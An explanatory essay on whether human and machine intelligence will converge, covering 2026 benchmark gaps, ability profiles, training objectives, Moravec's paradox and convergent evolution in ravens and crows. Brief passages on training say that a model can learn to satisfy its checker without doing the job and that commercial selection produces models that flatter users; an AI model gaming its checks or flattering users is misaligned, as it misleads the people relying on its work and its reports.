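# Will human and machine intelligence converge? Evolved minds, engineered minds and their different strengths

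## What it would mean for two kinds of mind to converge

GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that OpenAI released in September 2026, solves nearly all of a set of research-level mathematics problems but gets almost half the questions wrong on an easy test about pictures. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a well-known mathematics test. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and twenty people on 522 questions about photographs and video clips. The questions require no training, such as whether a car could fit between two parked ones or why a person stopped running after the bus. The people scored 93.1% and Astra scored 53.6%. One question, reproduced in Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), is whether two more white books would fit on a long library shelf. They would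 fit in the existing gaps, but Astra and two rival models, from Google and Anthropic, each answered no on all three attempts.

Part of the gap comes from how the testers chose their questions. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 draft questions and kept only those on which every reviewer agreed, so a high human score was close to guaranteed. That does not explain why the models do so badly. Letting Astra re-inspect the images step by step with software tools raised its score only to 59.3%, on a subset of the questions. In late October, a newer model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, led Scale Labs' leaderboard for the test with 55.4%.

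Still, lists of what AI cannot do become outdated within months. *How 'jagged intelligence' can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) reported in April that the leading systems failed to master any of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions that untrained people can solve. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The newest models also do well on simple questions. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives a score of 92.4% for Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on elementary prompts that test whether a model is right every time. Handling objects remains difficult. In a November test described in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong),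 nine models steered a simulated robot. The best played a toy piano, but none got a single item of laundry into the washing machine.

Natural selection shaped the abilities of people, and engineers shaped those of AI systems. Should one expect two kinds of mind with such different origins to end with the same strengths and weaknesses? They might instead stay specialised in different directions, or one might become at least as good as the other at everything. ("Mind" here means only something with abilities of this sort, and implies nothing about consciousness.)

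### Ability profiles

An ability profile is the pattern of levels that a mind reaches across many abilities. The picture test gives small profiles for people and for Astra, covering four abilities. People scored 97.0% on questions about time and cause, 94.9% on space and physical fit, 89.1% on social understanding and 89.2% on abstract patterns. Astra scored 58.2%, 53.6%, 46.1% and 55.6%. Both did best on time and cause and worst on social questions, so the two profiles have similar shapes, although Astra's scores are much lower. But a profile always depends on which abilities are included, and these two would no longer look alike if research mathematics were added, because Astra is near the maximum score there and most adults would score zero.

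Invented numbers make the possible outcomes easier to tell apart. Suppose one person and four machines are each scored from 0 to 100 on four abilities. The last column gives the average gap between each machine's scores and the person's, regardless of which is higher.

| | Mathematics | Programming | Judging a scene | Judging people | Mean | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 40 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 65 | – |
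| Same profile | 42 | 50 | 88 | 80 | 65 | 1 |
| Equal overall level, different profile | 96 | 90 | 40 | 34 | 65 | 48 |
| Coverage | 99 | 99 | 92 | 82 | 93 | 28 |
| Lasting specialisation | 99 | 99 | 60 | 50 | 77 | 42 |

Convergence here means movement towards the "same profile" row, with the average gap shrinking towards zero. An equal overall level is a much weaker condition, because two minds can both have a mean of 65 and share hardly any strengths. The claim that AI has "reached human level" therefore settles little when it rests on an average.

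Coverage means that one mind is at least as good as another at every ability considered. A machine covers a person if its level *m* and the person's level *h* satisfy *m* ≥ *h* on every line. The two minds can still be very different. The covering machine in the table is 59 points ahead in mathematics and 2 ahead in judging people, and its profile remains far from the human one. Adding a single ability at which the machine is worse than the person would end coverage.

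The machine in the bottom row could be the equal-level machine after some years of improvement. It has gained on every line and now has a higher mean than the person, who nevertheless keeps a clear lead in judging scenes and people. Whether such a lead *lasts* is a question about the course of development, and no single round of testing can answer it. (Real scores bring a further difficulty that the table hides, because 90% on one test and 90% on another need not stand for the same amount of ability.)

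Whether two systems converge in this sense is a separate question from whether they work the same way inside. A calculator and a schoolchild can get the same sums right by quite different procedures. Two systems might also encode pictures in similar ways but differ greatly in what they can do with them. How similar their inner workings are may still be evidence for or against convergence.

Machine intelligence is usually called "jagged" in this comparison. Metz credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, who wrote on social media in 2024 that some things work extremely well by human standards while others fail catastrophically, and that it is not always obvious which is which. In people, he added, knowledge and problem-solving skills are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues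 had already written of a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023, in a study of management consultants working with AI. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* gives a standard illustration, contrasting a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a best score of 50.6% on reading analogue clocks, where people score 90.1%. Jaggedness is thus unevenness relative to the human profile (a later index quantifies it), and people would be jagged relative to the machine's profile.

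### How natural selection shapes a mind

Natural selection requires three conditions. The members of a population vary, partly because genes mutate and recombine, and some of that variation affects how their nervous systems grow. Offspring inherit part of the variation. Some variants leave more surviving offspring than others. Over many generations, the variants that leave more offspring become common without anyone choosing them.

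Even a small advantage can make a genetic variant common. If one individual in a thousand carries a variant that yields 1% more surviving offspring, then, ignoring chance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation. The variant reaches half the population after about 700 generations, which for people is some 17,000 years at 25 years per generation.

Evolution favoured traits that raised the number of surviving descendants in the places where ancestors lived. In *The space of minds*, Karpathy lists what he sees as the results: drives for self-preservation, status and reproduction; ready-made responses such as fear and disgust; a great deal of brainpower for reading other agents; and curiosity and play. He also argues that animals come under more pressure to be general, because failing at any task means death for them. This is overstated, since animals often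 fail at tasks and survive. It is more plausible that a severe weakness in finding food, avoiding predators or getting on with companions is harmful, because the same animal has to do all three. Selection could not act on abilities that made no difference to reproduction, such as long division. A design also only had to be better than its competitors to spread, so evolution did not necessarily produce the best possible one.

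Genes alone do not fix a person's profile of abilities. The brain keeps adjusting throughout life, and a child picks up language, other people's habits and, with schooling, algebra. People do mathematics with a brain that natural selection shaped for other purposes. They pass on what they learn through teaching and writing, not through their genes, and today's language models are trained on that writing.

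### How engineers shape a model

Engineered optimisation starts from an objective that somebody chose. A modern AI system is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters; GPT-3, an OpenAI model of 2020, had about 175 billion. Its makers define a quantity, the loss, that is high when the output is bad. Then they use gradient descent. For each parameter, a procedure called back-propagation calculates how a tiny change would alter the loss, and the training program nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers it:

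new θ = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes that back-propagation computes, and η for the size of the step. Training repeats this step very many times. Unlike a genetic mutation, each change has a calculated direction.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model is trained to predict text written mostly by people. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example of a sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he…, where "deserved" is a likely next word and "grapes" is not. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave "deserved" a probability of 0.20, the loss is 1.61. After adjustments that raise the probability to 0.25, the loss falls to 1.39.

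Training a model to predict text rewards whatever helps it predict what people write, including grammar, facts, styles and common mistakes. It teaches the model little about things people seldom write down because everyone can see them. Metz similarly says that the internet holds comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. A question that spread online in February 2026, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, may show the effect. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* cites a test in which 42 of 53 models said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. In a later analysis of six open-source models, the short distance influenced the answer at least 8.7 times as much as the purpose of the trip. Many of those models are now out of date, and the wording of the question may partly explain the wrong answers.

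Further training turns the text predictor into an assistant. Human workers compare several answers to the same request, and their preferences guide another round of adjustment. The next stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for outcomes. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a checker marks each one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the successful kinds of attempt more probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, but there must be a way to tell success from failure thousands of times with little effort. This is easy for a sum or a computer program and hard for an essay. According to The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, Karpathy thinks this accounts for much of the difference in progress between fields. Qualities that the checker does not measure get no reward, and a model can learn to score well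 with the checker instead of doing the job. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, though that is one user's judgement.

The market also selects among models. Companies try out versions of a model on large numbers of users, keep the ones that bring people back and retire those that don't sell. Karpathy calls this commercial evolution and blames it for models that flatter users. It loosely resembles natural selection, in that variants compete and some survive. But unlike a species, a company can review its model's failures, commission training data for each of them and copy whatever worked for a rival.

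Evolution and training reward different things, but they are not independent. Pretraining uses text written by evolved minds, and human judgements enter again when workers rank answers. A large part of the dispute is over how much of the human profile of abilities models acquire from that text.

### The space of possible minds

Human minds and present-day AI systems occupy two regions of a much larger space of possible minds. Sloman (1984), in *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, argued for mapping the variety of mental skills and the designs behind them, in both animals and machines, rather than drawing one line between things that have minds and things that do not. Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, includes extraterrestrial minds and those that could have evolved on Earth but never did. In later work, Sloman paired the space of designs with a space of niches,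 which are sets of requirements that a design has to meet. He did not expect there to be a single right architecture, since many different ones succeed in different ways in biology. In these terms, convergence is the claim that minds that started as very different designs will arrive at similar ones.

Writers fall into three groups on that claim. Some expect different origins to leave lasting differences, and can cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hard for machines, or what the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel call strange intelligence. Others think that shared problems produce similar minds, because the same solutions work for anything that faces the same world. Still others hold that engineers can copy or surpass the full range of human abilities, whatever the resulting pattern of strengths. The three groups disagree about whether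 any intelligence is general, whether brains and machines come to represent the world alike, whether AI abilities are becoming less uneven, and whether anyone has reason to build machines that duplicate human abilities.

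## The case that different origins leave lasting differences

People who expect human and machine minds to stay different usually argue from how each came about. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A mind's ability profile reflects the process that made it.
2. Natural selection and engineered optimisation pursue different objectives, under different constraints and with different material.
3. It would therefore be a coincidence if the two processes produced the same profile across the board.

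No one author sets the argument out in exactly this form, but several have defended parts of it. An early version came from robotics.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that giving them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement was difficult or impossible. Marvin Minsky and Rodney Brooks made much the same observation in the 1980s. This surprised researchers, who already had programs for algebra and logic and had expected vision and common sense to follow soon. Brooks later remarked that early researchers had thought of intelligence as whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging.

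Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. He wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. Natural selection has refined them so well that people hardly notice them working. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It may not be very difficult in itself, but people find it hard because selection has had little time to improve it. The skills that evolution refined most are therefore the hardest for engineers to rebuild, even though people find them easy.

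If this is right, the difficulty of engineering a skill should be roughly proportional to how long the skill has been evolving. Robots still handle objects badly, as Moravec would have expected. But software now recognises faces well, and language models wrote fluent prose before they could multiply reliably, although speech is far older than arithmetic. This is probably because Moravec had in mind engineers who must work out how a skill operates and write it down as a program. A modern network learns from examples, so the supply of examples matters more. There are billions of sentences and photographs of faces to learn from, but very few records of what fingers feel and do while folding a shirt.

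The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects for a different reason. He thinks Moravec's paradox describes which problems AI researchers have found worth working on, and can't predict which will turn out to be hard. Tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, do tend to drop out of the comparison. This weakens the paradox as a forecasting rule, but it does less damage to Moravec's account of people, in which their strengths and weaknesses reflect how long natural selection has acted on each ability.

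### Three limits on human minds

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, takes up the constraints in the second premise. He argues that human minds have to solve all their problems with limited time, computation and communication. He derives from each limit traits that most people would simply call intelligent.

An 80-year life lasts only about 700,000 hours, so people have to learn from little data. Anyone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would have died before seeing them all. Learning from so little data requires a good inductive bias, which is anything other than the data that makes a learner favour some conclusions over others. A gazelle that runs shortly after birth depends almost entirely on inductive bias. Lifespan also determines how long exploring is worthwhile, since information is more useful when there are more chances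 left to use it. This may be why children explore so much and adults rely on what they already know.

The makers of a machine can often get more data. AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players, learned from several human lifetimes of simulated play. Griffiths estimated that a person talking without pause at 150 words a minute would need more than 5,000 years to produce the text used to train GPT-3. A system with that much data has less need to learn well from a few examples.

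Engineers can still build the human constraint in if they want to. In metalearning, or learning to learn, an outer loop of training adjusts a network's starting parameters θ so that an inner loop can pick up a new task quickly. One popular method minimises

L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ))

where Lₜ is the loss on task *t* and α is the size of one learning step. A good starting point, by this measure, is one from which a single step of gradient descent already does well on many tasks. Griffiths likens the outer loop to evolution and the inner loop to an individual's learning. He expects machines to resemble people more closely where data are scarce, as in particle physics, or where software must adapt to new users before they lose patience with it.

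People have limited computation because one brain of fixed capacity has to deal with everything, so they break problems into parts and set subgoals. A computer can solve a Rubik's cube without subgoals by looking up the shortest solution in a huge table. Every starting position has a solution of at most 20 moves, but these shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet and include subgoals such as finishing one side first. Go experts have similarly found some machine moves alien. When a program plays for a small expected advantage many moves later, its moves need not serve any subgoal that a commentator could name.

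The theory of rational metareasoning makes this precise. A reasoner with limited resources should choose the computation that maximises the expected value of the resulting action minus the cost of the computation. Suppose an exhaustive search leads to a result worth 0.95 and a rule of thumb to one worth 0.80, and that they cost a person 0.30 and 0.05 in time and effort. The person should use the rule, which nets 0.75 against 0.65. If computing is ten times cheaper for a machine, the machine should search, because it then nets 0.92 against 0.795. Both have chosen well, and their methods will go wrong on different problems. (Machines do not escape this limit altogether, since somebody pays for every calculation, but their owners can spend far more on a problem that justifies it.)

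Limited communication means people cannot copy the contents of one brain into another. Griffiths traces teaching, language and the accumulation of culture over generations to this limit. Engineers, by contrast, can load what one copy of a program has learned into all the others. Griffiths remarks that being destroyed might not be so bad for a system that could pass its data to another instance of itself.

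Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, roughly quantifies the difference by dividing the rate at which a system computes by the rate at which it communicates, a ratio he calls its embodiment factor. Simulating a human brain might take 10¹⁸ operations a second, while people talk or read at around 100 bits a second, so their factor is about 10¹⁶. A desktop computer at the time performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second and could send 10⁹ bits a second, so its factor was about 10. People can therefore share only a tiny fraction of what they compute. Lawrence thinks they make up for it by modelling one another in great detail. In one of his scenes, a woman whose mother has died is sitting silently on the sofa when her partner comes home. He goes to make her favourite hot drink, and when she hears the kettle, she understands that he knows about the death.

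These figures are very rough, because nobody knows how many operations a brain performs and the estimate is for simulating one. But the two ratios differ by a factor of 10¹⁵, so the gap would still be wide even if the errors were quite large.

Language is a harder case for the argument from constraints. Griffiths suggested that systems able to share data directly might lack language and teaching because they would not need them. Language has since become one of the things machines do best. They learned it from text that people wrote under the limits he describes, which shows that a machine can acquire the product of a human limit without having the limit.

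Griffiths treats the problems people face as a subset of those a machine might face, so his account does not imply that people will stay ahead at anything. He still expects a distinctively human flavour of intelligence to remain, even beside superhuman machines. This prediction is about people's methods and their pattern of strengths and weaknesses, so it could hold even if machines could do everything people can. He would expect a space probe with little power and slow contact with Earth to resemble human intelligence, because it would face many of the same limits as a person.

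### What each process rewards

Karpathy thinks the objective matters most, because it determines where optimisation ends up in the long run. He grants that brains and networks are made of different material and learn by different procedures. A brain also keeps learning, whereas a language model starts each time from the same fixed parameters.

An animal has to survive, whereas a language model is trained to imitate text, collect rewards and please users. Imitation makes the model a "shape shifter" that can continue any kind of writing in its data, and reinforcement learning adds a tendency to guess what the task is. Karpathy thinks this contrast explains why models can have odd gaps in their abilities. For example, a model could keep miscounting the r's in "strawberry" for as long as its makers trained it on other things.

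That example also poses a problem for his argument, because a company that trains its model on a notorious failure has changed the objective. Knowing where a fixed objective leads in the long run helps little when developers keep revising it. The argument explains why gaps appear in unexpected places better than it predicts which will remain. Karpathy himself calls the picture muddled, because models are trained on so much human writing.

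### An experiment on the marks of training

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested whether a training objective, in this case autoregression (predicting the next word from the words before it), has a lasting effect on what a model can do. They compare such an effect to human back pain, which biologists blame partly on a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

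They worked out their predictions before running the tests. A language model looks for the most probable output given some input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for all the others, and how common they are should make no difference. But a network's estimates are never perfect. In one coded sentence from the study, some names were "chanted for security reasons". Suppose a model gives "chanted" a fit of 0.9 and "changed" a fit of 0.1, and that "changed" is 50 times as probable in such a sentence. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model will answer "changed", as GPT-4 did.

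McCoy and colleagues gave eleven tasks to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Most of the tasks can be solved with a simple procedure that works for any words. The team varied the probability of the answers by using ordinary news sentences, the same sentences with some unlikely words put in, and scrambled versions of those. They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are no more complicated. One such comparison used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and hints, and it appears online over 100 times as often as a shift of 12.

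GPT-4's accuracy varied as follows:

| Task | What varied | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a 13-place cipher | Probability of the answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Probability of the answer | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Probability of the answer | 83% | 2% |
| Encode a sentence in the 13-place cipher | Probability of the input | 21% | 11% |
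| Translate into Pig Latin, a children's word game | Commonness of the variant | 42% | 23% |

GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages in the three most common shift ciphers, with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but less than 3% in each of the other 22. It sometimes produced a famous quotation instead of the correct message, decoding one sentence about a university professor as Hamlet's "To be or not to be". Asking it to work step by step raised its scores on the ciphers, but the same pattern remained. Models also often counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, because round numbers are common in text.

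The study provides less evidence about how models differ from people, because McCoy and colleagues tested no human participants. They point out that people also do better on familiar tasks and read probable sentences more easily. They suspect that people are less sensitive to familiarity and probability, because someone who understands one shift cipher can apply the same procedure to the rest. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

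OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September 2024, to reason through problems in steps, which allowed a further test. If training objectives have lasting effects, o1 should be better at these puzzles but still show the effects of having learned to predict text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found both. o1 did almost as well on the rare tasks as on the common ones, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. When the team made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with *i*, o1 again did better in alphabetical than in reverse alphabetical order. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, against 100% for first letters, but generated far more text when using second letters.

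No one seems to have published a rerun of the whole set on the models of 2026. In the closest study, *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a row. Each model was almost always right up to a certain length and then abruptly failed, whereas a person with a pencil has no such limit. The median limit was 50 items and the highest 627. Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of 2026, reached 317. Across release years, the median rose 1.6-fold while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold. Step-by-step reasoning did not change the median, although it used 224 times as many tokens.

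The failures look familiar, because many of the wrong answers were round numbers. One model counted to 89 when commas separated the items but only to 19 with a different symbol, whereas a general counting procedure would work equally well with either. But people guessing the size of a crowd also favour round numbers, and Dai and Fan do not attribute the limit to next-word training. They argue that notes made along the way don't help, because nothing ties a running total to its place in a row of identical items.

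Failures in older models are an unreliable guide to newer ones. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March rerun of a much-cited test in which adding an irrelevant detail to a mathematics problem made models answer wrongly. Most of the effect disappeared without the problems in which the detail might have mattered. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about such results. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some well-known failures as a quirk of outdated training, absent since GPT-5.5. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks reasoning models still mostly piece together patterns from their training data and seldom learn the underlying procedure. Everyone interviewed agreed that failures on certain tasks, especially in small open models, may not carry over to the newest systems.

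The evidence for the first premise is therefore good for models up to o1, but there is little for current ones. Software around a model can also hide a weakness that the network still has. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did much better on their tasks, and code would make counting identical items trivial. Such a system has different strengths and weaknesses from the network alone, even though the network's training was the same.

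### Savant systems and strange intelligence

Philosophers have concluded from mixed profiles of this kind that machines might become superintelligent without ever passing through a humanlike stage. Susan Schneider uses the term "savant system" for an AI that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others, and she counts present-day chatbots among them. By contrast, a "strict AGI" would be a system that nobody could tell from a normal person by its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks. Even if engineers repaired all of a chatbot's weaknesses, it would have to become worse at some things to meet that description. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a warning could therefore miss the arrival of superintelligence.

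Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, endorse this and take it further. They note that the idea of the savant is contentious, particularly among autistic people, whom others have often stereotyped as savants. They instead distinguish familiar intelligence, which resembles the typical human kind, from strange intelligence, which does not. The difference is a matter of degree and depends on who is comparing. To most people, a dog is more familiar than an octopus, but an octopus is still more familiar than an AI system, which does not have to find food or a mate. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI the strangest intelligence people have encountered so far.

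*Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (Schwitzgebel, 2023) argues that the world is too complicated for any limited mind to represent in full, so every mind relies on simplifications and shortcuts. There is rarely a single best set of them. An AI system is structured very differently from a brain and will use different shortcuts, so it should do much better than people at some tasks and make what look like stupid mistakes at others. AlphaGo won its 2016 match against a champion by four games to one, with some moves that no skilled human player would have made. In the game it lost, it made mistakes typical of simple computer programs. People have their own weak spots, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal.

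Image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures, provide some experimental support. Changing a picture in ways people cannot see will sometimes make a classifier give it an absurd label. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that classifiers respond consistently to real features of the image that are invisible to people. This suggests that the errors come from a method that works on most pictures but differs from the human one, and do not prove, as critics have claimed, that the programs understand nothing.

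Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI systems are "highly unlikely to replicate every human capacity" because of limits in data and optimisation as well as the difference in architecture. They predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as the architectures differ, even over machines that do very well at most of what professors and graduate students pride themselves on.

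This last prediction goes further than the argument behind it supports. Different shortcuts lead to different mistakes, but one mind could still make fewer mistakes than another on every kind of task. A machine with much more computing power may also need fewer shortcuts. Their examples of tasks that are hard for machines, everyday visual scenes and manual dexterity, have held up so far, as GPT-6 Astra's low score on the picture test suggests, but a present weakness doesn't show that the human advantage will last. Their case is stronger because a mind might have so many abilities. They stress that there is no definitive list, and the longer the list, the more areas in which people might stay ahead.

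### How much of a coincidence?

Some simple arithmetic shows what the conclusion rests on. Suppose a machine has a 0.3 chance of falling within the human range on each of ten abilities, and that its result on one has no bearing on the others. The chance that it matches on all ten is

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

or about 6 in a million. Now suppose the abilities are perfectly correlated, so that a machine within the human range on one is within it on all. The chance of a complete match is then 0.3. In both cases the machine matches people on three abilities on average, and the only difference is whether the matches come together. In between, if the ten abilities fall into three independent groups and those within a group always go together, the chance is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

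So the argument depends heavily on how strongly different abilities are correlated. Chilson and Schwitzgebel lean towards the view that they are largely independent, and doubt that general intelligence is a single thing even in people. Many psychologists would reply that a general factor, one statistical dimension, accounts for much of the correlation between people's test scores. But even a strong general factor in machines would not guarantee that their abilities match people's, because abilities that rise together may all rise past the human range.

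The 0.3 is just as important, and it is also an invented figure. If training on human text raised the chance to 0.9 for each ability, a machine would match on all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, even if the abilities were uncorrelated. We can't estimate this chance from differences of origin, particularly when humans wrote most of what the machine learns from.

The prediction that people will keep a lead somewhere depends on similar assumptions. If a machine has a 95% chance of at least equalling people on each of 100 independent abilities, the chance that it does so on all of them is only 0.6%. If the chance per ability rises to 99.9%, the chance for all 100 is 90%. A long list of abilities therefore makes a human lead likely only while engineers leave a fair number of gaps in what machines can do.

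Different causes can also have similar effects. Birds and bats, for example, evolved flight separately, which biologists call convergent evolution. Natural selection also produced both people and octopuses, whose abilities have little in common. A mind's origin matters mainly because of the demands the mind had to meet, and two very different processes could impose similar demands. The premises therefore support a presumption that the profiles will differ, but evidence of shared demands could overturn it.

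## The case that shared problems produce similar minds

Dolphins descend from land animals, but they have much the same shape as sharks because few shapes move quickly through water. Minds might come to resemble one another for the same reason. Anything that has to see, remember and plan does so in the same physical world. If only a few methods work well there, any process that keeps improving a mind should eventually arrive at one of them, and the mind's origin would mainly affect how long that took.

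Most of the evidence comes from convergent evolution. The Cambridge palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, argues that natural selection has few workable options, citing how often separate lineages evolve the same ones. Flight evolved at least twice among the theropods, the group of dinosaurs that includes birds. Some bacteria build compartments with many-sided protein walls that look very like the coats of viruses. A single-celled parasite of worms has come to resemble a tapeworm, with attachment organs and a chain of segments that break away. Conway Morris also thinks that something very like a human being was inevitable.

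A list of matches cannot establish that much, because it leaves out lineages that faced similar conditions and evolved differently. But some of the matches involve thinking, and those are directly relevant to whether minds converge.

### Ravens, crows and apes

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 320 million years ago, and birds lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. But songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (Pika, Sima and colleagues, 2020). Corvids, the crow family, do several things that people once associated with apes. Western scrub jays seem to remember specific past events, and according to *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* they hide food, steal from one another's stores and try to foil thieves. In *Cognitive Processes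 Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows*, Wimpenny, Weir and colleagues (2009) tested seven crows on tasks requiring up to three tools in sequence. Several primates use tools in this way, but only one bird species was known to do so.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) reports the best-known experiment on planning. The experiment tested two skills that ravens do not practise in the wild, so that an instinct for storing food could not explain success. Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each task. In one task they learned to get food out of a box with a stone, and in the other they learned to trade a token with a person for food. Before the first trial of the stone task, the experimenters showed each bird the baited box while the bird had no stone, then took the box away. An hour later, in a different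 place, they offered a tray with the stone and three useless objects. They brought the box back 15 minutes after the bird had chosen.

A bird choosing at random would pick the right object a quarter of the time. The ravens chose the stone and used it in 11 of 14 trials on average, and they picked the token 143 times out of 144. With an overnight delay of 17 hours, they succeeded in 89% of stone trials and 96% of token trials. In another version, the tray also held food that was less attractive than the reward they could get later. The ravens passed it up in about 73% of trials, and in every trial when they could use the stone or token without the long wait. They did at least as well with tools as apes had, and better than apes at bartering.

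Planning may not have evolved twice, however. Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, simulated animals that cannot imagine the future and only learn how valuable things are from what follows them. After each event, the learned value *w* of a thing changes by

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

where u′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate. Lind gave the good food a value of 6 and set α at 0.2. Suppose the box and the stone both start at zero. The first time a raven gets food from the box, the value of the box rises to 0.2 × 6, or 1.2. The next time the raven takes a stone to the box, the value of the stone rises to 0.2 × 1.2, or 0.24, because the stone led to something that now has value. After enough repetitions the stone is worth almost as much as the food, and the raven will take it from the tray without any thought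 of later.

Lind simulated 500 animals, and their choices followed the same broad pattern as those of the real ravens and apes in earlier studies. The simulated ravens chose the stone less often than the real ones, perhaps because the real birds had years of experience with people and objects. Lind's model resembles the reinforcement learning that engineers use. Most animals, including many invertebrates, can learn by association, so ravens and apes probably inherited this ability from a common ancestor. If so, the experiment would show what an old, shared method can do in two kinds of brain.

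A stricter experiment makes this explanation less likely. In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) taught crows to use a stick, a stone and a hook, each with a different device. A crow saw one device with food inside, waited five minutes in another compartment, and then chose between the three tools, a ball and a bit of apple. Ten minutes later it could go back to the device. The team had taught this sequence only with the device that required the stick, so the stick had earned the crows the most food. The test used the other two devices, for which the stick was useless. Guessing would give the right tool in two of ten trials on average. Three of the four crows chose it in nine, seven and seven trials, and the fourth in three.

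A crow that took the object with the best record would have chosen the stick. Boeckle and colleagues still cannot rule out a more complicated form of associative learning, and only four of their nine crows reached the test. The study is good evidence for flexible planning in a few birds.

Planning is only one ability, and Pika and colleagues came closer to comparing whole ability profiles by giving eight ravens a set of tests designed for primates. The ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orang-utans at comparing quantities and at working out what a person was trying to do. They did slightly worse at understanding causes and communicating, and clearly worse at keeping track of food hidden under moving cups. The evidence that the gap varied between abilities was borderline (p = 0.059). The spatial result surprised the researchers, because ravens store food and have to find it again.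 They suggest that the birds may have treated the human tester as a rival. In another study, parrots scored at chance on every part of a similar set of tests, although other research shows they are clever. Tests designed for one kind of mind may therefore underrate another.

### Running evolution again

Stephen Jay Gould, also a palaeontologist, expected far less repetition. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life* he imagined rewinding and replaying the tape of life, and he predicted a radically different result. He thought any important change at an early step would alter everything after it. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* describes one way this can happen. Some mutations help only organisms that already carry certain others, so the order in which mutations occur affects how a lineage can evolve.

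In 1988, Richard Lenski began an experiment similar to rerunning the history of life. He founded twelve identical populations of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, and gave them all the same liquid to live in. It contains a little glucose and a lot of citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot feed on when oxygen is present. All twelve populations became fitter, meaning that they came to outgrow their own ancestors, which Lenski's team had kept frozen. But *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no population could use the citrate for over 30,000 generations, although billions of mutations had occurred in each. By generation 31,500 one population could, and its numbers grew. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* reports that none of the other eleven had gained this ability after 70,000 generations.

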